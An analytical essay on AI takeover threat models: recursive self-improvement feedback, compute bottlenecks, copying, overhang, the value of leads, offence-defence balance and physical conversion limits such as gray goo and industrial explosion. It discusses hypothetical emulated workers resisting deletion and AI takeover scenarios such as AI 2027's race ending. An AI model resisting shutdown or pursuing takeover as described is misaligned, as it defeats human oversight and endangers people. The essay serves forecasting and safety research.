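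The same thing could happen with AI in a more dangerous setting. An electricity regulator might understandably ban AI from control rooms for ten years. If attackers then started using AI to break into power stations faster than staff could respond, the regulator would have to approve a defensive system within days. It would have nobody who knew how such systems fail, so it would rely on the supplier's word, and it might have to give the system more control than a cautious adopter would have allowed.

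In the small model, catching up can add a lot of risk. With n = 2, an institution that moves up one level a year for ten years takes on a total step risk of 10b. If it stands still for nine years and makes all ten moves in the tenth, its average speed over the decade is the same, but its total step risk is 100b.

Late adopters do have the advantage of learning from other people's mistakes. A hospital that waits for its neighbours to test a diagnostic program may avoid an expensive failure. This advantage depends on being able to choose when to adopt and having staff who understand what went wrong elsewhere. An institution can keep both by running the technology on a small scale alongside its existing methods, with people still making the decisions, so that it has some experience before it needs to rely on the technology.

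## Which features make a rapid takeover more likely

Late adopters can usually catch up by copying whoever went first. A takeover requires a leader who gets too far ahead for that to work, or who can stop everyone else from trying. In a long series of blog posts in 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one small project could get that far ahead with AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with contributions from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. "Foom" was their word for a very fast jump in an AI's capability.

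Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that would use its tools to improve its tools until it could suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals the first mouse, along with hypertext and videoconferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough to make useful tools, which also need thousands of small improvements, usually from a large community of builders and users.

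Yudkowsky thought the feedback in Engelbart's project had been too weak, because a better computer mouse does little to make its inventor smarter. He compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. With 57 layers, each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas the intensity would have levelled off if the average had been 0.9994.

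### Feedback

Economists can ask the same question about AI research. Let A be the amount of research that a fixed stock of computers can do with the current AI software. If AI does all the work of improving that software, then

A'/A is proportional to A^(1 - 1/r)

where A'/A is the growth rate of A, and r is the number of times A doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Better software supplies more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is steady. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

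At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so even an endless series of doublings would take only about 4.8 times as long as the first. In practice, the software would hit some limit before then. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

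| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 4.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |

Published estimates of r do not settle which row applies. Their central values range from 0.8 to 4, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The paper splits r into separate returns to the efficiency of AI software and to its capability, and argues that progress accelerates only if both exceed 1. It estimates the return to efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of its simulations.

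The historical estimates may also be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some software improvements work well only at a large scale. One example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Researchers may therefore have credited software alone with gains that also required more computing power.

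### How strong the loop is now

The formula describes a laboratory where AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the loop could sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in staff or computing power.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They put the return to research, their counterpart of r, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself only if 4.5 more points at least double the amount of effective research, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

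The actual gain seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers estimated in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it is right, the gain is about 9 percent per point. For a gain of 15 percent per point, Claude would have had to make the engineers about nine times as productive.

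This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the recent gain may be higher. If the last doubling of productivity came in the last four points, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point. The threshold also depends on the return to research. At a return of 2, well inside the published range, the threshold would fall to just under 8 percent, below the 9 percent average, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. In a note about the paper, two of its authors at the testing organisation METR (2026) call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

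AI companies have published more direct evidence about AI research, though nearly all of it describes their own products:

- Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company's coding tool appeared, and output of code per person has risen eightfold, as *RSI Is the New AGI* reports.
- Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, while its 2025 models had managed 50 percent.
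- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, so the total may still be small.
- The longest tasks that leading AI systems could handle grew from about 4 minutes of a person's time in 2023 to about 12 hours in early 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. He argues that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours.

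None of these figures measures how much faster research is going, though Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its research is probably more relevant. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over 90 percent of the work, and the 50-fold speed-up in *AI 2027* would require 98 percent. Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end of automation, when AI takes over the last few human tasks. This calculation assumes that Claude doesn't help people with the work they still lead, so the true gain is likely to be larger.

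### Computing power as a brake

A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. The data support two versions of the model. In one, the two are good substitutes, so more AI researchers could keep speeding up research. In the other, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest models, they are hardly substitutes at all.

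*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Whitfill, considers a middle case. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research and labour one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research output by only 26 percent. This cuts the effective value of r to a third of its original value, which on their figures puts it below 1. Growth would accelerate only if the original r exceeded 3.

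A bottleneck can also put a ceiling on the speed of research, however many AI researchers there are. One standard economic formula for such limits implies a maximum speed-up of about 30 times, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. The ceiling is very sensitive to how well labour can replace computers. With equal weights on the two, a substitution parameter of -0.5 gives a ceiling of 4, -0.2 gives 32, and -0.1 gives about 1,000. A ceiling of 30 would rule out the pace of *AI 2027* but still allow a year of progress every twelve days.

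Researchers might get around some of these limits by learning more from small experiments or finding methods that need less computing power. But AI might improve only part of the process. If half the cost of running a model comes from a component that AI cannot improve, then even making the other half free would only double the model's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be best at improvements that are easy to check.

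Over several years, the economy could supply the missing computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI takes over all software research and only 5 percent of research in other sectors. Outsiders would see this loop more easily than one confined to a laboratory, because companies would have to buy chips and build power stations.

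### Cheap copying

Raising and educating a new engineer takes about twenty years, while copying a program that can do an engineer's job takes as long as copying a file. Shulman's first guest post in 2008 focused on copying. He imagined a project that had just produced a working brain emulation for less than an engineer's salary. The project would no longer need to find experts, because it could scan a few of its own best people, run the emulations at high speed so they could learn whatever they lacked, and then make as many copies as its computers could hold.

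Shulman wrote this down as a small model. Let s be the number of researcher-years spent on improving emulations, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then s grows at the rate h × e, and e rises with s. If e is proportional to s^r, this is the same feedback formula as before. In this version of the model, ten times the hardware makes every step ten times faster, but whether the doublings get shorter still depends on r. Shulman, by contrast, thought that adding this much hardware would set off an immediate explosion. A tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the doublings don't get shorter.

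In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon adds that digital minds could run faster than people. If a project had a four-year lead and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than human brains, it would have four thousand years of thinking time before its rivals caught up. Salamon hoped the leader would spend those years on safety.

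Something similar is beginning with AI, without the emulations. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. AI copies are less useful if computers for experiments are scarce. With the one-third weight on labour, a hundred times as many researchers would speed up research less than fivefold. Identical copies may also share blind spots, so adding more is unlikely to catch what the first one missed.

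Copying could affect politics as well as research. A ruler whose soldiers were all copies of one loyal person might never face a mutiny. Shulman suggested that a government could thoroughly test these copies and regularly reset them to an earlier state if their loyalty drifted. Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate so well, since even twins fight.

Shulman's second post used this reply against Hanson, who expected emulations to earn little more than the cost of running them and to face "eviction" from their computers if they could not pay. Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, who all specialize in one programming language. A new language appears, copies of another programmer, Bob, know it better, and the Alices learn that a company is about to delete them all. If the Alices would accept deletion, their owners could presumably use equally obedient copies to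 take over the world, but if the Alices would resist, people who own capital could not count on keeping it.

This is a strong argument against assuming that property rights would protect everyone. But a person may obey a court that takes away his house and still refuse to join an invasion, and the same could be true of an emulation.

### Overhang

An overhang can build up while one necessary input is still missing. Brain emulation needs brain scans, a way to model a working brain from them, and computers that can run the result.

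If **computing power** is the last requirement for human emulation to be met, the first emulation will be expensive. In Sandberg's simulations, a million dollars then buys at most one emulation, and perhaps only a thousandth of one, so emulations would spread only as prices fell.

If modelling is the last requirement to be met, computers will have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, and the first success could lead to very large numbers of emulations almost at once. A million dollars would most likely buy fewer than a thousand emulations, but in the upper tail of the simulations it would buy billions.

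If **scanning** comes last, there are just as many cheap computers, but only a few scanned brains to run on them. Copies of a handful of people could then make up a large part of the workforce, which is the situation Shulman worried about. There might be somewhat more warning than if modelling came last, because scanning a whole brain is an engineering project whose progress outsiders could measure.

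Computing power comes last in 56 percent of Sandberg's scenarios. With an older set of computer prices, it comes last in 32 percent, modelling in 51 percent and scanning in 17 percent. Whether the sudden cases (modelling or scanning last) are more likely than the gradual one (computing power last) therefore depends on which price data is used.

In AI, people usually raise overhang as an objection to pausing development. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If companies stopped training larger models for two years but kept buying chips at that rate, they would have about 11 times as many when they resumed. They could then move to much larger models in a single step, with less chance to test the sizes in between.

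The size of the overhang depends on the pause. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for new models, and a pause that also limited chip production would create a much smaller overhang. Even a large jump afterwards would mostly be catching up, since without the pause people would have had the same chips and two more years of software research. An overhang therefore makes progress more abrupt when a pause ends, but does not normally make AI more advanced on a given date than it would have been without the pause.

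Learning to use the extra chips well might also take time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that because researchers develop algorithms for the computers they expect to have, they have little reason to find out in advance what would work at 11 times the scale.

### Sudden jumps

Some technologies seem to improve suddenly, without a long feedback process. Yudkowsky's main example was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and share about 95 percent of their genetic material, yet only humans build cities. He suggested that one change led to another in humans, perhaps with better models of other minds leading to language and then to politics, while chimpanzees never began that sequence. If AI design has a similar threshold, one project could cross it long before its rivals.

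Paul Christiano challenged this in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution selected for survival, not skill at technology, so there was no pressure for chimpanzees to become steadily better inventors. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make useful systems at every stage. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is quite good at it, and that system will already be in wide use. The more powerful AI would then arrive in a richer, faster-moving world where others already had AI nearly as good.

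Christiano proposed using world output to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. World output now takes around fifteen years or more to double, so even his slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than today's and might be over before many legislatures could respond. He thought people often misunderstood slow takeoff, which also means that AI has large effects sooner.

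Technology has sometimes advanced in sudden jumps, though few of them gave anyone much power. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where one invention produced more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and in 2020 listed ten that it considered large and well supported. They include the *Great Eastern*, an enormous ship launched in 1858, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid the same year. The ship was a commercial failure, and the cable stopped working within weeks. Most of the cases AI Impacts studied were ones people had suggested as likely jumps, so its list does not show how common jumps are among inventions in general.

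The atomic bomb is the most worrying case on the list, because it was a jump in destructive power. The first bombs released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not take over the world. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946, and Soviet armies occupied much of Europe.

Brain emulation could produce a comparable jump. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains that engineers would in effect be copying a finished design from nature. Gradual improvements to the tools might achieve almost nothing until the copy suddenly worked. AI developers cannot count on a finished design in the same way, so this is a weaker reason to expect a jump in AI.

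### What a lead is worth

A project that is six months ahead may be slightly better than its nearest rival or overwhelmingly better. If both are growing at the same steady rate, the leader's advantage is

2^(lead / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Four months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| One month | 4 times | 64 times |
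| One week | about 400 times | 67 million times |

Hanson found it hard to see how the first project to produce a brain emulation could be much more than a year ahead. A one-year lead is a small advantage if the economy doubles every fifteen years. But he has also suggested that an economy of emulations might double every month or so, and a one-year lead would then amount to about 4,000-fold growth. His view is consistent only if the leader loses most of its lead before growth becomes that fast. He expected this to happen because regulators and customers would need months or years to accept emulations, and competitors would be learning during that time.

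If growth is accelerating, a lead can become more valuable without getting longer. Suppose r = 1.5 and two projects are on the same path, two months apart. Under the formula, the leader's capability approaches infinity at some date, though in reality it would approach some limit. A year before that date, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable as the follower. Two months before, it is 8 times as capable, and one month before, 27 times. If r is below 1, the leader's advantage shrinks instead, even if neither project learns from the other. A small difference in r could therefore determine whether the race ends in a near tie.

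A project can be ahead of its nearest rival and still be weaker than everyone else combined. If it begins with one ten-thousandth of the world's resources and gains a 64-fold advantage, it still has less than 1 percent of the total. It would need more than 13 doublings from its original size to match the rest of the world, even if everyone else stood still. Superior technology might make up the difference, as it did when small European forces conquered much larger populations. But others can respond by cutting off the project's chips and electricity, which is easier to do while it is small.

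### Leaks, trade and secrecy

A lead lasts only until rivals can copy it. Hanson listed more than a dozen influences on how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead, including the number of competitors, the importance of a few design choices, and how easily information leaks. Early humans gained an enormous advantage over chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human inventions. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller advantages because their neighbours could learn from them.

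Yudkowsky expected AI to be more like the first case. AI programs in 2008 had very different designs, so improvements and learned knowledge were hard to move from one to another. He thought even two AIs with the same design might form such different concepts of an apple that neither could read the other's thoughts.

On this point, AI has since developed more as Hanson expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which checks their predictions about fifteen years later, notes that most leading systems now use transformers and that researchers routinely reuse parts of one system in another. They can also combine two closely related models by averaging their internal numbers. The review also favours Hanson on the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person. Training a leading model has taken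 huge numbers of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than a computer in a basement.

Yudkowsky did better on other questions. He correctly dismissed Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand, which Hanson considered promising. He also expected AI to arrive before brain emulation. Neither man's record settles their main disagreement, since nobody has yet built an AI that can improve itself without human help.

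If leaks give rivals everything a leader learns after three months, the leader can never be more than three months ahead, however long it has been working. Shulman pointed out that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. A three-month lead is a minor advantage with yearly doubling, but a factor of eight with monthly doubling. Secrecy also depends on the people involved. Shulman noted that the Manhattan Project kept its work from the Nazis better than from the Soviet Union, because some of its scientists sympathised with communism.

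Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether a leading project would keep its technology to itself. Hanson expected it to start selling emulations as soon as they were cheaper than human workers, because the revenue would be irresistible. Shulman thought the project would earn more by using the emulations to improve its own technology. Yudkowsky agreed with Shulman, since the project would get its researchers "wholesale instead of retail".

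Hanson replied that this ignored opportunity cost. A company that uses an emulation itself gives up the money a customer would have paid for it. If supplying itself at wholesale prices gave a company such an advantage, companies would join in huge cooperatives, but conglomerates are often less efficient than separate firms. Miller added that a rival with worse technology but good prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up.

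These objections are good when everyone can buy emulations at the market price, but weaker if selling them gives away the secret or if the leader does not expect markets to survive. Shulman also expected governments to take over such a company's technology under national security laws, so the leader could be a state that was not trying to make a profit.

AI companies now sell access to their models and also use them to improve the next ones. The gap between the top American companies is no more than about two months, which suggests that secrets have not lasted very long. It is weaker evidence of how long secrets would last at companies that stop publishing or hold back their best models.

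### When attack outruns defence

A leader could have a large advantage and still be unable to take over, because attacking is often harder than defending. An old military rule of thumb is that attackers need about three times the defenders' strength to capture a prepared position. At that ratio, a two-month lead is enough if capability doubles every month, but not if it doubles every four months. If an attacker needed a hundred times the defenders' strength, even a six-month lead with monthly doubling would not be enough.

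Attackers could also have the advantage. An intruder needs only one way into a computer network, while its owner has to protect every entrance. Someone using a biological weapon has a similar advantage, since one release could threaten people everywhere. Greater intelligence might also help defenders find weak points first, but that helps only if they can repair them before an attacker arrives.

Miller compared a world with limited resources to ten people on an island with a limited supply of food. If they live longer when others die and do not much value company, each has a reason to kill the rest. If attack also became much easier than defence, waiting would be dangerous for everyone. He reminded Hanson that the mathematician John von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. Shulman thought that if attack were easy, the winner would more often disarm everyone else than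 kill them, but this would still be a takeover.

Hanson compared such arguments to a paranoid speech in which every neighbour is secretly planning total war. He noted that war has become rarer and that a cheaper kind of worker need not be used as a weapon. He also thought that people who expect a war often help to bring it about. Shulman answered that countries are peaceful partly because they gain from trade, and that this reason for peace would disappear if foreign workers could no longer earn enough to live on. Shulman did not conclude that war was certain, but he wanted treaties with inspections so that nobody would have to rely on the leader's good intentions.

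When a technology changes the balance between attack and defence, rivals may have good reason to fear one another even if they would all prefer peace. If the balance stays the same, a leader has much less reason to attack first. Nuclear weapons made attack easy, but the ability to retaliate has so far helped to deter it. A state that could destroy its rivals' missiles and submarines in one strike would no longer face that deterrent.

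The feedback loop might speed up some military abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in tasks that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. A project could therefore gain a huge advantage in breaking into computers while remaining ordinary at running an army. Whether it could take over would depend partly on how many weapons, factories and power stations people had connected to computers it could break into, and on how quickly it could build its own.

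### What would show each feature

Researchers could look for these features before a takeover became possible.

| Feature | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Algorithms improve at a rising rate while staff and computing power stay the same |
| Copying | Adding AI researchers speeds up research a great deal, even with no extra computers for experiments |
| Overhang | A new kind of system first works on a tiny share of the computers already available |
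| Valuable leads | Rivals take several doubling times to match a new system |
| Secrecy | Companies use much better systems internally than they sell, and rivals cannot reproduce them |
| Easy attack | Attackers with a new system gain more than defenders who have the same system |

The first two would need data that AI companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of their technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people and computers. A company could also give randomly chosen teams more AI researchers or more computing power and compare the results. A less expensive method is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computers, and with both. If doubling the researchers would achieve almost as much as doubling both, computing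 power is not limiting progress much.

Rapid progress alone would be weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because companies can also speed things up by spending more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. When the number is above 1, an improvement in one generation leads to larger total improvements in later generations. The paper suggests measuring how much AI contributes to research, how well improvements carry over to the next system, how long each development cycle takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder. The number could pass 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up, and the leading developer might already have completed several cycles by the time test scores made it obvious.

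## How fast matter and energy could be converted

Converting land and sunlight to other uses takes diggers, factories and power stations, which have to be built however quickly AI software improves. People now use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 6,000 times as much, or about 12.6 doublings. Energy use would match that sunlight in nearly 300 years if it grew by 3 percent a year, or in about 13 years if it doubled every year.

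The Sun gives off about 3 billion times as much energy as the Earth absorbs. Growing to use all of it would take another 32 doublings, which would last about 740 years at 3 percent growth or 32 years at one doubling a year. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* similarly estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times today's energy, and solar power from space a further billion times that.

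### What the calculation leaves out

A solar farm captures only a small part of the light that falls on it. It produces about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over nights, winters and the gaps between panels. Supplying 20 terawatts would take about 2 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. After six doublings of that supply, solar farms would cover 86 percent of the world's land, leaving no room for a seventh. Better panels, floating panels and electric machines that waste less energy than engines might allow a few more doublings.

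The calculation also assumes that energy use grows at the same rate as output. In many rich countries, output has grown faster than energy use for decades, but this is less likely in an economy that mostly builds machines.

Heat is the more basic problem. Solar power adds little of it, because sunlight that the Earth absorbs ends up as heat whether or not a panel catches it. Nuclear power, and power beamed down from space, add new heat. Releasing 1,200 terawatts from such sources, 60 times what people use now, would add heat equal to 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight and eventually warm the planet by nearly 2°C, on standard estimates of how the climate responds. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in six years. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, thermodynamics will limit it in the coming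 decades before data or capital does.

### Machines that eat living things

In 1986 Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, warned that self-copying machines the size of bacteria could blow around the world like pollen and destroy all life within days. People came to call this scenario "gray goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated what would slow such machines down. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would build one by accident.

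Freitas estimated that a machine able to digest any kind of living matter would need at least 70 million atoms and about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of a single machine could use up the carbon in all living things in just over two hours. In practice they would first have to reach it, and machines drifting on the wind from one release point would take about a month to go round the world. An attacker who released them in a million places could cut that to 40 minutes. The machines might also run short of some elements, and a lack of sulphur alone could make copying up to 41 times slower.

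Waste heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of these machines releases 100 megajoules, about as much as burning two kilograms of petrol. At full speed, the machines' heat would burn the material they consume. Once the planet is as hot as the machines can withstand, each doubling of their total mass has to take about twice as long as the one before. On his figures, the last doubling would take about 12 days if the Earth's surface reached the boiling point of water, and about 20 months if it warmed by only 4°C. He thought climate monitoring would detect a 4°C rise immediately. Faster replication would release heat more quickly, so people would notice it sooner.

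The 20-month estimate is probably too long. It implies that the machines release about 5 × 10^23 joules during the last doubling, but Freitas calculated that burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10^23 joules. Any further energy would have to come from sources such as sunlight, which warms the planet anyway. Releasing 10^23 joules while keeping the warming to 4°C would take about four months. Machines that wasted a thousandth as much energy could finish the last doubling in about 20 minutes without boiling anything, though Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

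If the machines run on sunlight, heat gives no warning. In one of Freitas's scenarios, airborne machines build themselves from carbon dioxide and spread across the sky. After about 1.85 days they block 1 percent of the sunlight, enough for instruments to detect, and three and a half hours later they cover the whole sky. Freitas nevertheless concluded that every scenario he examined allows early detection. He suggested that better dust monitors might find the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final density, but that would still give only about 14 hours' warning.

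Rock is a poorer target than living matter because it contains little usable energy. Machines that consumed rock and ran on sunlight would need about 2.6 years, under ideal conditions, to match the mass of all living things. By then they would have used up the top centimetre of the continents.

Freitas called for an immediate moratorium on building self-copying machines that can forage for themselves, for infrared satellites to watch for hot spots, and for a long programme of research on defences. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed hard numbers in a debate that had mostly relied on generalities, although he had several concerns about them. Another message in that discussion, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that armies would have much better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons long before anyone could build machines to eat the biosphere. A good defence against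 gray goo would not protect against those weapons.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, set out to show how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. Launching the probes would take a great deal of energy, so they estimated how long automated machinery would need to dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They assumed that:

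- the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the planet as useful power;
- a tenth of that power launches material into space, and the rest goes on processing or is lost;
- turning the material into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years;
- half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the material is removed in the last four years. Every five years, one square kilometre of collectors provides enough energy to launch the material for several hundred more, so halving one of the efficiencies would add only a few years. But taking ten years to process each batch instead of five would nearly double the total.

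Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core as a worry, and it may be the tightest limit on how fast Mercury could be taken apart. Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If heat equal to 1 percent of that stayed behind during the last four years of the work, the surface would average more than 2,000°C, well above the melting point of iron. Keeping it below 1,000°C would stretch those four years to about 50, or to about 500 if the loss were 10 percent. Engineers could remove some heat by launching material while it was still hot, but the estimate of 31 years still looks very optimistic.

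In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman also criticises the estimate, while admiring the paper as "exploratory engineering", the study of machines that physics allows but nobody can yet build.

### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, begins with machines much closer to existing ones. It describes three stages.

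| Stage | Pace |
|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Physical output grows perhaps tenfold within a few years |
| Robots replace the workers and build more robots | The stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year |
| Tiny machines build things atom by atom | Doubling takes days or weeks |

In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the same stages and the case for weekly doubling.

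The yearly figure has the best support because it can be checked against industrial statistics. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses American government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into making more. At present, reinvesting everything would achieve little because nobody would be free to work in the extra factories, but robots would remove that limit. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

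His more technical *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* gives a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they could in an emergency, and nine months if they never stop. These figures allow for construction delays and a doubling of the equipment that mining needs. If people also consume a fair share of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Energy use growing at those rates would equal the sunlight reaching Earth in about 27 or 15 years.

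The calculation excludes new technology. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* adds that factories with no human workers could do without offices, lunches and driver's cabs, which would speed things up. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a range of economic models and likewise finds that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically.

Growth would start more slowly because today's economy is set up to make consumer goods and services. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Those first years would be the best time to pass laws about what the factories may use, because the build-up would be obvious but still fairly small.

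### What could hold the factories back

Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so it could become several times more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper is a difficult case. In an economy ten times the size of today's, miners would work ore containing about 0.15 percent copper, down from 0.5 percent now, and would need over three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper sits inside ordinary minerals and takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. Manufacturers could replace most copper wiring with aluminium, though the wires would need about 1.6 times the cross-section.

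But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings. At 6,000 times today's output, with the same mix of materials, industry would use up all the world's identified iron ore in about three weeks. Iron makes up around 5 percent of the Earth's crust, so miners could turn to ordinary rock, but nobody has statistics for an economy that depends on it. Binder's tables, which are good evidence about the first few doublings, therefore provide hardly any evidence about the twelfth.

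Oil would run short early, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double about every two years at today's costs.

Weekly doubling looks impossible with present technology. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an economy powered by such panels can't double in a week. Duckweed, a tiny pond plant, doubles in a few days on sunlight alone, which shows that physics allows much faster growth, but unlike an industrial economy, it doesn't have to make materials such as steel.

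A factory that makes 99 percent of its own parts still cannot copy itself without the other 1 percent. Advanced chips are a likely obstacle, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* thought that doubling the output of the best chips every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, but he said he had not investigated it in detail. Even a small share could limit growth if the other equipment doesn't work without chips. Factories might manage with older chips, which are easier to make.

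A shortage of human workers could also limit growth. Jones and Tonetti use an economic model with "weak links", in which every task is essential and the ones that machines cannot do hold back everything else. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers. For output to grow 6,000-fold, people could be needed for no more than one task in 6,000. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks long before then, which is plausible for factory work but remains a guess.

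### Conversion without a takeover

Ordinary investment could cover the land with factories, even without the machine takeover that precedes this in the race ending of *AI 2027*. A company could buy a field, build a robot factory on it, sell what the factory makes and buy the next field. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* models investors who put a share of national output into fully automated factories, which then reinvest everything they produce. The factories eventually dominate the economy however small the share is, though a smaller share delays this. If the factories began at a thousandth of the size of the rest of the economy and doubled every 1.2 years, while the rest grew by 3 percent a year, they would catch up in about 12 years.

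Another reader of Binder's first post asked who would buy all these goods if people remained in charge. One reply was that countries could spend any amount on an arms race, or on remaking the world to fit an ideology. Binder thinks that if economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. A country could therefore gain the power to dominate the others through investment alone.

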